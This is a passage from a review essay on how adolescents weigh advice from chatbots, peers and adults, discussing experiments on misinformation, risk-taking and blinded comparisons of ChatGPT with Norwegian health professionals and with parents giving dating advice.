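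This habit can stop a student from learning how reliable the chatbot is. When the chatbot gets 15 of 20 questions right, a student might notice all five errors but blame her own wording and leave them out of the count. She would then have a record of 15 right answers and no wrong ones, and should put the chance that the next answer is right at 94 per cent. That is less accurate than the 91 per cent estimated by the student who missed four of the errors. If she also rephrases questions until she gets answers she likes and counts those as successes, her estimate will rise further.

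A teenager who blames her own wording for a chatbot's error is sometimes right. In Abdelghani and colleagues' study, the precise suggested questions produced a good explanation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the vague ones and 39 per cent for questions the pupils wrote themselves. But a vague question doesn't justify an invented reference, since the chatbot could have asked what she meant or said that it had no source. She also needs to know how often the chatbot is right when she asks in her own words, so the errors that follow her bad questions should count against its reliability until she learns to ask better ones.

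Some lessons may even encourage pupils to blame themselves for a chatbot's errors. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* describes software that secretly made some of the chatbots' replies fluent but wrong, so that pupils would meet plausible errors. It did this only while a pupil's design scored badly for clarity, precision or coherence. A pupil in that classroom who blamed her own instructions for an error was therefore right, but she could easily assume the same of ChatGPT, which can make things up however carefully she words her question.

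The Shanghai interviews can't show how common self-blame is. Qiu and colleagues chose experienced users who were willing to talk, so students who had given up on chatbots after a few bad answers were unlikely to be included. Some interviewees reacted sensibly to errors by asking fewer questions of the kind the chatbot had got wrong. To measure self-blame, researchers could show students the same false answer after either a clear or a muddled question, ask what caused the error, and see how much they trust the next answer. Students who blame the question even when it was clear are making excuses for the chatbot.

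### A Bayesian account of belief

In a 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Ma and colleagues propose a more general explanation of how adolescents respond to misinformation, based on a Bayesian framework for how young people update their beliefs on social media. They also set out an agenda for testing the framework.

In a Bayesian model, a person combines her existing belief, called her prior, with new evidence, and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* explains that a student who is sure of her own experience should therefore adjust her opinion only slightly towards a peer's, but should adjust it more if the peer seems very confident. The formula for how much weight it is best to give advice about a bottle of cola follows the same principle.

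How certain people are of a prior belief matters as much as what they believe, so one error should lower trust in a familiar teacher less than trust in a stranger. Ma, Westhoff and van Duijvenvoorde (2022), in *Uncertainty about others’ trustworthiness increases during adolescence and guides social information sampling*, had 157 people aged 10 to 24 gather information about peers before deciding whether to trust them. Prior beliefs about others' trustworthiness became less certain during adolescence. Between the ages of 10 and 16, participants gradually relied less on these beliefs and more on the evidence they had gathered. If this carries over to chatbots, a 15-year-old should revise her trust after an error more readily than a 10-year-old, provided she notices the error and treats it as evidence about the chatbot.

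The framework also predicts which falsehoods adolescents will believe. Hofmans and van den Bos (2022), in *Social learning across adolescence*, argue that people are generally more open to peer influence in adolescence than at any other age, so teenagers should give extra weight to a friend's claim. Universiteit Leiden's *How adolescents can become resilient to digital misinformation* (2025), a summary of Ma and colleagues' article, adds that teenagers respond more strongly than adults to emotional messages. They are also drawn to positive content, which may protect them from some scare stories but expose them to misleading wellness trends. They often rely on familiarity, so repeated claims can easily seem trustworthy.

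Repetition can mislead even a good reasoner. For example, a girl might think there is a 30 per cent chance that a skin cream cures acne. If a friend who is right about such things 80 per cent of the time tells her that it does, her estimate should rise to 63 per cent. If three equally reliable friends say so and she treats them as independent, it should rise to 96 per cent. But if all three watched the same video, they are effectively one source, and her estimate should be closer to 63 per cent. She would make the same mistake if she asked one chatbot three times and counted its matching answers as three confirmations.

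The main difficulty with the theory is that it can explain opposite results, since researchers can attribute following friends to weak priors and ignoring them to strong ones. They can avoid this circularity by measuring how certain each student is, and predicting how far her belief will shift, before she hears the claim. People also use simpler rules, such as copying the majority or sticking with their first answer, and it isn't yet clear how the balance between these rules and Bayesian reasoning changes during adolescence.

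### A message from Sam

*The Role of Harm, Misinformer Age, and Information Scrutiny on Adolescents’ Trust* (Farooq, Rutland and McGuire, 2025) tested part of the prediction about peers in an experiment with 131 British pupils aged 14 to 17. The researchers asked the pupils to imagine a new variant of Covid-19. Each pupil then saw a group chat message falsely suggesting that the variant spread less through the air than older ones. The sender, Sam, was either a school friend of the same age or an adult family friend. The pupils rated how trustworthy they found Sam and Sam's information, from 1 to 7.

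Sam's age made almost no difference to pupils' ratings. Sam averaged 3.63 as a peer and 3.66 as an adult, and the results make a difference of more than about half a point unlikely. Pupils were more doubtful about the message, which averaged 2.66 from the peer and 2.80 from the adult. The ratings showed no sign of a general preference for peers, at least on a health question where adults may have seemed better informed.

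Sam's age did affect how some pupils explained their ratings. Pupils who said they seldom scrutinise information were more likely to mention their relationship with Sam or Sam's personality, but only when Sam was a peer. Pupils who reported more epistemic vigilance, meaning they said they scrutinise information more, were more likely to mention evidence or expertise when explaining their trust in Sam, but they trusted Sam and the message as much as the others did.

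These pupils may have been unusually attentive, because Farooq and colleagues excluded 72 of the original 203 for failing questions about what they had read. The experiment also included no true messages, so a pupil who gave Sam's information a low rating may have recognised the falsehood or may distrust everything in a group chat.

The clearest result was that pupils trusted Sam more when the variant threatened their own age group, with an average of 3.97 compared with 3.37 when the risk was lower. Farooq and colleagues had expected the pupils at higher risk to be more critical. Those pupils' trust in the message itself did not rise reliably. Farooq and colleagues suggest that people in a crisis need information and become more willing to trust whoever provides it. Pupils at higher risk may also have trusted Sam more because the news that the variant spreads less through the air was more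 reassuring to them.

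## Testing advice when a choice is risky

A teenager can believe everything a chatbot tells her about a danger and still ignore its advice. Suppose a 15-year-old's friends are jumping off a harbour wall, and she believes a chatbot that tells her the chance of injury is 10 per cent. If the approval she would win with a safe jump is worth 10 points to her, and an injury would take away 60, jumping is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3 points, so she jumps. For a girl who values the approval at only 5 points but the injury the same, jumping is worth −1.5 points, so she stays on the wall. Both girls trust the chatbot's figure completely, so a questionnaire about the figure's accuracy could not predict which of them would jump. Their friends probably know less about the odds than the chatbot does, but it is the friends' approval that is at stake.

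Underestimating risks doesn't seem to be the main reason teenagers take them. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015) asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 8 to 59, to rate the risk of everyday acts such as cycling without a helmet from 0 to 10. The average rating was 5.6 at ages 12 to 14, 5.2 at 15 to 18 and 5.5 at 26 and over, and neither group of teenagers differed reliably from those adults. In a doctoral dissertation, Rosenbaum (2017) notes that programmes to reduce adolescent risk-taking usually describe the bad outcomes, and that there is little evidence this prevents risk-taking.

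### Why adolescents take risks

One influential explanation for adolescent risk-taking is uneven brain development. The brain's response to rewards peaks in adolescence, while the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control, continues to develop into early adulthood. *Towards a New Dynamic Interaction Model of Adolescent CUD Manifestation*, a review of research on cannabis use disorder, describes this mismatch as a possible cause. If so, good advice from either an AI or a person often fails because the reward is too tempting at the moment of choice.

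The evidence for this account is mixed. In *Adolescents’ heightened risk-seeking in a probabilistic gambling task*, risky choices peaked at about age 14, as the mismatch predicts. But in *When Do Peers Influence Adolescent Males’ Risk-Taking*, neither reward sensitivity nor self-control explained how much boys gambled when they didn't know the odds.

The cannabis review describes another account, the "life-span wisdom model", in which adolescents explore by taking risks, partly because new experiences make them wiser. A boy who ignores advice and tries something himself may be worse off this time, but he learns something he could not have learned by following the advice.

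A third account is that adolescents want their peers to accept them and are especially sensitive to rejection, so a girl may follow a friend's advice even when she thinks the friend is wrong.

The accounts disagree about what would help. If teenagers take risks to find out what happens, a trustworthy chatbot could make some of those risks unnecessary by telling them. It would help much less if they already know what might happen and want the reward anyway, or if they want to impress someone. But the accounts overlap, because approval is itself a reward and a new experience can be both exciting and informative. Opportunity matters too, since few 10-year-olds get to spend an afternoon at the harbour without an adult. *Peer influence and risk taking behaviour during adolescence*, National Elf Service's summary of work by the psychologist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, points out that parents and society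 give adolescents more freedom.

### Wrong advice from a peer and an older adult

In *Consider the Source*, Lourenco, Decker and colleagues (2015) found that wrong advice from an older adult influenced adolescents more than wrong advice from a peer, the opposite of what they had expected.

The analysis covered 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 25 adults aged 18 to 30. On each turn, participants saw a pair of coloured treasure chests, chose one and learned whether they were right. Each of the four pairs appeared 60 times. In one pair, the better chest was right 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In the other three pairs, the rates were 70 and 30 per cent.

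For two of the 70/30 pairs, participants also received advice, supposedly from people who had already played. One adviser was a peer of the same sex and about the same age, and the other was an adult who participants thought was about 43. Each adviser was shown in a photograph with a written message and a picture of a chest. Each recommended the chest that was right only 30 per cent of the time. Because this advice contradicted what participants would learn from playing, any lasting preference for a recommended chest was probably due to the adviser.

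Most participants followed the advisers' suggestions when each pair first appeared. Among the adolescents, 75 per cent followed the peer and 70 per cent followed the older adult. Both age groups then learned from the results, and by the end of this phase they chose the better chests more often than chance.

In a second phase, participants chose one chest from every pair of the eight chests, without learning the results. Three of these chests had been right 30 per cent of the time: the one the adult recommended, the one the peer recommended and one that nobody recommended. Participants preferred the adult's chest to the one that nobody recommended, but they did not prefer the peer's chest to it.

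Lourenco and colleagues measured the remaining influence with a bias score, which compares how a recommended chest and the unrecommended one fare against the best and worst chests:

bias = ½ × [(share choosing best over unrecommended − share choosing best over recommended) + (share choosing recommended over worst − share choosing unrecommended over worst)]

Suppose a girl chooses the best chest over the unrecommended one 85 per cent of the time, but over the one the adult recommended only 75 per cent of the time. Against the worst chest, she chooses the adult's chest 66 per cent of the time and the unrecommended one 60 per cent. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so her bias score is their average, 0.08. The average bias towards the older adult's advice was also 0.08, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.16. The peer's advice had no reliable effect on the score.

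The adolescents' scores did not differ reliably from the adults', but the groups were too small to rule out a difference. With 20 people in one group and 25 in the other, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

Participants' opinions of the advice were a poor guide to its influence. Of the 40 who answered questions afterwards, 35 said they had come to doubt both advisers, and participants rated neither adviser as more helpful than the other. The adolescents identified more with the peer than with the adult. Lourenco and colleagues suggest that people may credit older adults with more general expertise without realising it, but they did not ask participants how credible each adviser seemed.

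The two messages also differed in content. The peer admitted that the task "was difficult at first", while the adult called it a good workout for the memory, so some participants may have responded more to the adult's apparent ease with the game than to the adult's age. Both advisers were strangers, and a wrong choice meant only a missed reward, so the result doesn't show that a 14-year-old would listen to an adult over her best friend at the harbour.

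### Good advice from a peer

In *The computational basis of following advice in adolescents*, Rodriguez Buritica, Heekeren and van den Bos (2019) tested how long people keep following good advice. The participants were 24 children aged 8 to 10, 24 adolescents aged 13 to 15 and 25 adults aged 18 to 22. They made 210 choices among four decks of cards that could each win or lose them points. Two decks gained them an average of 10 points and two gained them 2.5. Before starting, each participant received a recommendation for one of the good decks, supposedly from a peer of the same age who had already played.

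All the adolescents chose the recommended deck on their first turn, compared with 85 per cent of the children and 86 per cent of the adults. The adolescents then shifted towards the other good deck, while the adults mostly kept their preference for the recommended one. With every 60 or so choices, the adolescents' odds of choosing the recommended deck over the other good one fell by about 14 per cent relative to the adults'.

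Rodriguez Buritica and colleagues explained this with a learning model, in which a player has an expectation for each deck and updates it after every choice:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (payoff − old expectation)

Advice can enter this model in two ways. It can raise the player's starting expectation, which then fades. If advice leads a player to expect 25 points from a deck that pays 10 on average, and the learning rate is 0.1, the expectation falls to about 12 after 20 choices. Advice can also act as a permanent bonus, as if every card from the recommended deck paid, say, 3 extra points. The expectation then settles at 13 instead of 10, and experience never removes the difference.

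The model that best fitted the choices included both effects. Advice raised the starting expectation most in adolescents, but the bonus was similar at all ages. Adolescents still left the recommended deck sooner than adults because they explored more, meaning they were more willing to choose a deck that currently looked slightly worse. Children also explored, but they reacted more strongly to losses and benefited less from what they found.

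Whether exploring helps depends on the alternatives. Rodriguez Buritica and colleagues simulated a game in which the good deck that wasn't recommended gave 12.5 points, and the simulated adolescents found it sooner than the simulated adults and scored slightly more. When that deck gave 7.5 points, exploring lowered the simulated adolescents' scores. In the real experiment the two good decks were equal, so switching from the recommended one to the other made no difference.

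The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, most adolescents started by following a peer, and experience then weakened the peer's influence. Learning from experience works well in a game that gives feedback every few seconds, but badly for rare accidents. A girl who ignores a correct warning about the harbour wall has a 59 per cent chance of jumping five times without injury, and if she does, she may conclude that the chatbot was wrong.

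### Being watched, being advised and hearing others' opinions

The classic evidence that peers increase risk-taking comes from Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*. They assigned 306 people in three age groups (13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 and over) to complete tasks either alone or with two peers. In one, a computer driving game, players decided how far to keep going after a traffic light turned amber. Driving further earned more points, but if the light turned red they crashed and lost the points for that round. People took more risks with peers than alone, and the effect was stronger in the two younger groups.

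The peers in this experiment could talk freely. Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, point out that players may therefore have responded to their friends' presence, to what the friends said, or to what they already knew about the friends' attitude to risk. They used invented peers to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being advised. Their 40 adolescents (aged 11 to 18) and 24 adults (aged 20 to 38) saw photographs of three strangers who were supposedly playing online.

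In the riskiest gambles, participants chose between a 10 per cent chance of 900 points and a 90 per cent chance of 100 points. Both options are worth 90 points on average.

| Situation | Ages 11–18 who took the long shot | Ages 20–38 who took the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Playing in private | 40% | 26% |
| Watched by peers | 46% | 16% |
| Advised to take the long shot | 73% | 91% |
| Advised to play safe | 31% | 9% |

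The percentages are average shares of choices. When observed, adolescents took clearly more risks than adults, mainly because the adults became more cautious while the adolescents' behaviour hardly changed.

Advice had a larger effect than observation, and adults followed both safe and risky advice more than adolescents did. Adolescents' risky choices still fell from 40 to 31 per cent with safe advice, so Haddad and colleagues' description of them as resisting it is a little strong. The comparison between ages is also uncertain. The researchers excluded four adults who did not believe the peers were real, but could not do the same for adolescents because fewer than half came back to answer the question. Some adolescents may have ignored the advice because they did not believe it came from real peers.

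Friends' advice also mattered in *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, a simulated driving experiment with real peer groups. Adolescents crashed much more often when their passengers both liked taking risks and actively guided their decisions.

A teenager can also learn what other people think without anyone watching or advising her. After the museum visitors rated each risk, Knoll and colleagues showed them a rating that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or adults, and asked them to rate the risk again. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the other rating, which is much like measuring the weight of advice. On average, children aged 8 to 11 moved 33 per cent of the way. The figure was 27 per cent at ages 12 to 14, 18 per cent at 15 to 18, 12 per cent at 19 to 25 and 7 per cent at 26 and over.

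Only the 12- to 14-year-olds moved further towards teenagers' ratings than towards adults', and the gap was just a few percentage points, based on the coefficients in Knoll and colleagues' model. Those aged 15 to 18 made no reliable distinction. Visitors saw only random ratings, so neither group was the better informant, and visitors risked nothing by agreeing with either.

In the harbour wall example, hearing that other teenagers think the jump is dangerous could raise a girl's estimate of the chance of injury. Having her friends watch could make their approval matter more to her. A friend who urges her to jump could affect both. A chatbot can readily change her estimate, but it has little control over her friends' approval. If she reads its answer aloud to her friends, she is taking a machine's advice in front of them, and an experiment that tests her alone with the chatbot would not measure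 how their presence affects her.

### Avatars and robots that encourage or discourage risk

A PubMed search finds no experiment in which a chatbot advises adolescents on a risky choice, although there may be one elsewhere. In the closest study, *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023), 113 Italian pupils aged 16 to 18 played a game in which each key press inflates a balloon and raises the possible score, but may burst it.

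Each pupil first inflated 30 balloons alone, then another 30 with an animated character on the screen. The character looked like either a young adult or a robot but always had the same voice. Every few seconds it either urged the pupil on, with phrases such as "don't stop", or advised caution.

Pupils who heard the cautious phrases pressed the key an average of 1,042 times, down from 1,158 when they played alone. Those who heard encouragement averaged 1,202 presses, almost the same as their 1,204 alone. The robot and the human-looking character had similar effects.

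Di Dio and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that virtual characters could protect teenagers. But the pupils who heard the cautious phrases averaged only 303 points, compared with 404 when they played alone. If the aim was to score points, the character's advice was bad and the pupils relied on it too much. Researchers therefore can't judge whether advice is good only by whether it reduces risk.

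The result is also harder to interpret because everyone played alone first, so practice or boredom could have changed how they played the second time. The difference between the cautious and encouraging characters is more convincing because both groups played in the same order. A silent character would have helped show whether caution slowed pupils down, encouragement kept them going, or both.

In an experiment by Hanoch and colleagues, which Di Dio and colleagues describe, undergraduates took more risks in the balloon game with a robot that encouraged them than with a silent robot or alone. The robot's physical presence may partly explain why its encouragement had more effect than an animated character's. The undergraduates were also older than Di Dio and colleagues' pupils, and each played under only one condition.

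The closest evidence on children concerns conformity rather than risk. Di Dio and colleagues review some studies in which children and adults went along with robots that gave wrong answers, and another that found no such effect.

The Italian pupils' response to caution seems to conflict with Haddad and colleagues' finding that adolescents were reluctant to follow safe advice. This may be because Haddad's participants could see the exact odds, whereas the pupils had to guess when a balloon would burst. Di Dio and colleagues cite an experiment by Osmont and colleagues in which peers' cautious choices made adolescents more cautious when they didn't know the risk. Age may also matter, since Braams and colleagues found that older adolescents were more likely than younger ones to follow other people's safe choices. A 13-year-old might therefore not have slowed down as the 16- to 18-year-olds did.

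### A peer, an expert or neither

The main argument for treating a chatbot as a peer is that it talks like one. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as teenagers and asked chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. The chatbots often replied in a friendly way and validated the supposed teenager's feelings. But a friendly tone gives a chatbot only part of a friend's influence. A chatbot can't exclude a teenager from social plans, and classmates won't know whether the teenager followed its advice unless someone shares the conversation.

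The same replies also resembled an expert's. They usually listed things to do, and when a persona kept asking how to lose weight quickly, the chatbots explained why they didn't recommend it. *Differential neurobiological effects of expert advice on risky choice in adolescents* (Engelmann, Moore and colleagues, 2012) reports that expert advice reduced risk-taking across development, although different brain systems seemed to be involved at different ages. If teenagers see a chatbot as knowledgeable, its wrong advice might keep influencing them, as the older adult's did in the treasure-chest game.

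Some evidence also suggests that a chatbot might have less influence than either. Before the experiment with two advisers, Decker and colleagues ran a similar learning task in which the wrong advice appeared on the screen without being attributed to anyone. According to Lourenco and colleagues, the advice did not bias children and adolescents in that experiment, although advice had biased adults in earlier experiments of this kind. A chatbot's answer is also text on a screen, and a teenager may discard it just as quickly once experience contradicts it. But a teenager who has used the same chatbot for a year has reasons to trust it that don't apply to an anonymous instruction.

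The source may matter less when the advice is good. Rodriguez Buritica and colleagues cite a study by Goodyear and colleagues in which people used reliable advice equally whether it came from a human or a machine. Rodriguez Buritica's team asks whether adolescents would respond to advice from a computer as they did to advice from a peer, but their experiment did not test this.

Comparing a chatbot to an expert seems most plausible when a teenager needs to know the odds, and comparing it to a peer seems least plausible when she wants approval. The subject of the advice probably matters as much as the source. In a study by Ruggeri and colleagues, described by Di Dio and colleagues, adolescents were more likely to follow a peer than an adult when the behaviour was helping others, whereas children preferred to follow the adult. A teenager could therefore treat a chatbot as an expert on head injuries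 but ignore it on whether her friends will laugh at her.

### The same wrong advice from three sources

Researchers could test these possibilities by adapting the treasure-chest game. They would give participants identically worded wrong advice, but attribute it to a chatbot, a peer or an adult. Some participants would receive it with no source, and others would receive no advice. Researchers would need to compare participants aged 12 to 14, 15 to 17 and over 18, because Knoll and colleagues found that only early adolescents preferred teenagers' opinions.

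The first choice would measure how readily participants accept each source's advice, and later choices would measure how quickly they abandon it. The final phase without feedback would measure any remaining influence. Participants should also rate their trust in each source before and after the game, since the advice in Lourenco and colleagues' experiment influenced people who said they doubted it.

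Each source should also give right advice about some chests, so that researchers can compare both over-reliance and under-reliance across the three sources.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the original. The results for the older adult's advice imply that bias scores have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Researchers would therefore need about 140 people per source in each age group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 between two sources. If every participant heard from all the sources, about 45 per age group might be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Lourenco and colleagues found between the adult and the peer. But participants would have more advice to remember, and Lourenco and colleagues suspect that the demands of their task had already weakened the effect of advice. Small studies also tend to overestimate effects, so 45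 is probably too few.

In a second version, peers could watch some of the participants play. If only the unwatched participants follow a chatbot's advice, the watched ones may still believe the chatbot but care more about how they look to their peers. Researchers could also include a chest that usually pays well but occasionally wipes out a player's winnings, and have each source correctly warn against it. They could then see whose warning participants still follow after opening the chest several times without a loss.

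## Comparing human and AI advice with the source hidden or named

If a chatbot, a peer and an adult give the same advice in the same words, any difference in their influence must come from the source. But real informants use different words, so a teenager who prefers a chatbot's answer to a nurse's may like the answer itself or may think well of chatbots. Researchers can separate these explanations by naming the source of each answer to some readers and hiding it from others.

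### Hidden names and false names

Suppose a boy asks how to get to sleep before an exam, and a nurse and a chatbot each write a reply. Researchers randomly divide readers into two groups, and everyone rates both replies from 1 to 7. Readers who aren't told who wrote each reply give the nurse's an average of 5.0 and the chatbot's 5.4. Readers who are told give them 5.3 and 5.1. The chatbot's reply is ahead by 0.4 points when readers judge only the words. Naming the sources raises the nurse's score by 0.3 and lowers the chatbot's by 0.3, so reputation shifts this comparison by 0.6 points in the nurse's favor.

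Readers who aren't told who wrote a reply may still guess. If they believe the replies come from a helpline, most will probably assume a person wrote them. Learning that a nurse wrote one reply then tells them little, but learning that a chatbot wrote the other may surprise them.

If readers find the chatbot's reply cold only when it is correctly labeled, the label may have made a warm reply seem cold, or it may have helped them notice that the reply was cold. In a stricter version of the experiment, researchers also swap the names on the two replies. If the nurse's reply seems colder under the chatbot's name than under the nurse's, the label caused the difference.

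Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, attributed the same health advice to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The 1,502 American adults in the study (mean age 47) found the advice more credible when it was attributed to the human nurse.

The stricter version requires researchers to deceive participants about who wrote the advice. A girl who sleeps badly might follow a tip because she wrongly believes a nurse wrote it. Researchers can tell participants the truth at the end, but some will have left by then, and others may conclude that labels on health advice can't be trusted. One compromise is to have a nurse check and approve the chatbot's reply. Researchers can then truthfully tell some readers that a chatbot wrote it and others that a nurse approved it, although this tests the effect of a nurse's approval more than that of her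 authorship.

### ChatGPT against Norwegian health professionals

The most detailed experiment of this kind with young people used only true labels. For *AI Aversion?*, Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026) took 36 real mental health questions from ung.no, a Norwegian government service where health professionals answer anonymous questions from people aged 13 to 20. They kept the professionals' replies and, in May 2023, put the same questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4).

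In June 2024, 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 each read two of the questions and both replies to each. The researchers told 224 of them only that the replies came from an "online help service", and removed giveaways such as ChatGPT's statement that an AI cannot provide a diagnosis. The other 216 saw each reply labelled as written by a health professional or by ChatGPT.

Participants rated replies on a 1-to-7 agreement scale for validation (whether the reply made the person asking feel seen and heard), relevance, clarity and utility. Human and AI replies both averaged above 5 on every measure in both groups, so participants were comparing replies they generally liked.

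| Scale | Authors hidden | Authors named |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | ChatGPT ahead by 0.14 | Professionals ahead by 0.19 |
| Relevance | ChatGPT ahead by 0.17 | No reliable difference (professionals by 0.04) |
| Clarity | ChatGPT ahead by 0.25 | No reliable difference (ChatGPT by 0.09) |
| Utility | ChatGPT ahead by 0.27 | No reliable difference (ChatGPT by 0.03) |

These effect sizes are in standard deviations. Brandtzaeg and colleagues report a test statistic, t, for each comparison, and dividing t by the square root of the number of participants gives the effect size. All the effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, the largest effect, 0.27, would mean that only about 60 per cent of participants found ChatGPT's replies more useful than the professionals'.

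Naming the source had a clearer effect on which replies participants would recommend. When the source was hidden, 39 per cent favoured ChatGPT's replies, 27 per cent favoured the professionals' and 34 per cent recommended both equally. When it was named, 24 per cent favoured ChatGPT's, 46 per cent favoured the professionals' and 31 per cent recommended both equally. ChatGPT's share fell by 15 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 6 to 24. The preference for ChatGPT when the source was hidden is less certain, because chance could explain why the three shares were uneven.

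Other research has found a similar reversal. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people judging written replies tend to find AI's more empathic than humans', even doctors', but that several studies suggest an AI label lowers satisfaction and perceived empathy. Brandtzaeg and colleagues point out that most research comparing AI's advice with experts' has involved older people.

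The Norwegian comparison was somewhat unfair to the professionals, because the service's rules prevent them from giving healthcare recommendations, while ChatGPT had no such restriction. The researchers also excluded about a third of the people they recruited, mostly for leaving the written questions blank or giving nonsense answers, so the remaining participants may have read more carefully than most people their age. ChatGPT's replies were more than three years old by December 2026, so a current chatbot might do better or worse.

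### Aversion to AI or favouring humans

Telling participants who wrote the advice could have lowered their opinion of ChatGPT (AI aversion) or raised their opinion of the professionals (human favouritism). Brandtzaeg and colleagues conclude that both probably happened.

The ratings give slightly better evidence of aversion to AI. Among participants who knew who had written the responses, ChatGPT's validation score was about 0.23 standard deviations lower and the professionals' was about 0.16 higher. Only the drop was statistically reliable, and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold the same researchers used in a companion study to account for testing four scales. No other rating changed reliably for either source. The two changes were so similar in size that the experiment can't establish which reaction was stronger. In an earlier study by Zhang and Gosline, cited by Brandtzaeg and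 colleagues, people rated content more highly when they knew a human had been involved but did not mark it down for AI involvement.

Participants' written comments suggest that knowing who wrote the advice changed what they noticed in it. When the authors were named, the share who praised ChatGPT's advice as concrete fell from 34 to 22 per cent, and the share who called it too general rose from 7 to 19 per cent. Complaints that it was cold or too factual rose from 8 to 16 per cent. The share who praised the professionals' advice as concrete rose from 5 to 16 per cent. Praise for the professionals' compassionate tone barely changed, at 30 per cent with the authors hidden and 34 per cent with them named, so readers seem to have recognised the warmth of the advice without knowing who wrote it.

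Almost a quarter of the participants who knew who had written the replies said they liked a reply partly because it came from a health professional. They may have valued the writer's qualification more than the fact that the writer was human, since the label "health professional" conveys both. The Michigan children who chose between a doctor, another adult and a chatbot seemed to care much more about the qualification. A third label, such as "a volunteer aged 20", would help separate the two. If participants also preferred the volunteer's replies to ChatGPT's, that would show that being human matters in itself.

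Brandtzaeg and colleagues define "AI aversion" as distrust of AI even when it performs as well as or better than people, but they didn't assess the quality of either set of replies, so the term may not fit their results. If the professionals gave better advice, it was sensible for participants to change their minds on seeing the names. A 17-year-old usually can't tell from the text alone whether advice about panic attacks is sound, so a professional qualification is a reasonable guide. Brandtzaeg and colleagues acknowledge that distrust of AI may protect people from relying on it too much.

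### Asking the professionals

The companion study, *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026), showed the same questions and replies to 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 from six Norwegian high schools and to 31 professionals who write such replies for ung.no. Neither group knew who had written which reply.

The pupils rated ChatGPT's replies as more relevant and useful than the professionals'. In their recommendations, 52 per cent favoured ChatGPT and 19 per cent favoured the professionals, a much wider gap than in the larger experiment. Four-fifths of the pupils were girls and they took part in class, so the two samples differed in several ways.

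The professionals showed no reliable preference, with 42 per cent favouring ChatGPT's replies and 35 per cent favouring those written by their own service. Thirty-one professionals are too few to support Skjuve and colleagues' description of pupils and professionals as equally likely to recommend each source. The true share favouring ChatGPT could plausibly be almost 30 percentage points higher among pupils than among professionals, or about 10 points lower.

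Eighty-four per cent of the professionals mentioned at least one problem with the replies, compared with 49 per cent of the pupils. The professionals complained more often that ChatGPT was too factual, and four of the 31 objected that it brought up medical diagnoses, a complaint made by only 2 per cent of the pupils. One professional thought a reply treated the person asking as ill, but a pupil could easily take the same diagnosis as a sign of expertise.

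The professionals' ratings are not a reliable standard for judging the pupils' ratings. Both groups used the same four scales, none of which measures whether the advice is correct. The professionals were also used to the service's guidelines, so they may have marked ChatGPT down for breaking rules it had never been given. Blinding may have worked less well for them, because a few of the human replies still mentioned ung.no and they would know their colleagues' style. A better standard would be ratings from clinicians outside the service who score each reply against written criteria for safe advice.

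### Dating advice from parents and language models

The participants in the Norwegian experiments were mostly 17 or older. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* tested 404 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and compared advice from language models with advice from parents. Each participant read three realistic dating conflicts from a relationship advice app, each followed by advice from one of these sources. The models were ChatGPT or Gemini, unmodified, and AskElle, which its developers had further trained to give relationship advice. Participants rated how well the advice would help someone cope, how likely they would be to act on it and how trustworthy it was.

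The language models' advice scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the parents' across these ratings. The estimated probability that the models had any advantage was over 99 per cent, but the advantage was modest. A randomly chosen rating of a model's advice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a parent's about 58 per cent of the time.

The study's abstract does not say whether participants knew who had written the advice. It says the researchers randomly assigned the advice to "either an LLM or a parent", which could describe the real author or the name participants saw. If the source was hidden, the result agrees with the Norwegian ones and concerns only the text. If participants knew the source, these teenagers trusted a machine's advice more than a parent's despite the label. That would be much more surprising, because Castelo and colleagues, whom Brandtzaeg and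 colleagues cite, found more aversion to algorithms on subjective matters such as dating advice. Until the labelling is clear, the study is best treated as evidence about how the advice was written.

In its analysis of the wording, the parents' advice tended to play down the participants' feelings and treat their problems as temporary and superficial. ChatGPT and Gemini were so affirming that they sometimes reinforced an extreme view of the situation, which could keep a teenager brooding on it. The most successful replies accepted the feelings but questioned the interpretation, then set out clear steps with examples of what to say.

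Suppose a girl's boyfriend hasn't answered her messages all day, and she has decided that he wants to break up. "You'll have forgotten him by summer" dismisses her feelings. "You deserve better than someone who ignores you" supports her but treats her guess as fact. A better reply would acknowledge that waiting is miserable, point out that he may have had football practice, and suggest a message she could send that evening. A parent could write that as well as any chatbot, so the parents' lower score may reflect how they phrased their advice more than what they know. The parents in the study presumably weren't the participants' own, so they couldn't use any knowledge of the child or the boyfriend.

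The two kinds of language model did equally well on average, but their ratings depended on the order in which participants read the advice. Participants preferred ChatGPT or Gemini when its advice came first, and strongly preferred AskElle when its advice came third. According to the abstract, generic advice is likely to become less effective when teenagers consult an AI repeatedly. Three replies to three different problems in one experiment are weak evidence for that. A study in which teenagers used one of the models for several weeks would be a better test.

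AskElle's commercial prospects also depend partly on such results. According to Alpha High School, one of its students founded the app and plans to market it on a large scale once "expert-backed research" has validated it. The claims about AskElle's advantage over other chatbots therefore need an independent test, but this is no reason to dismiss the comparison with parents, since ChatGPT and Gemini also outperformed parents.

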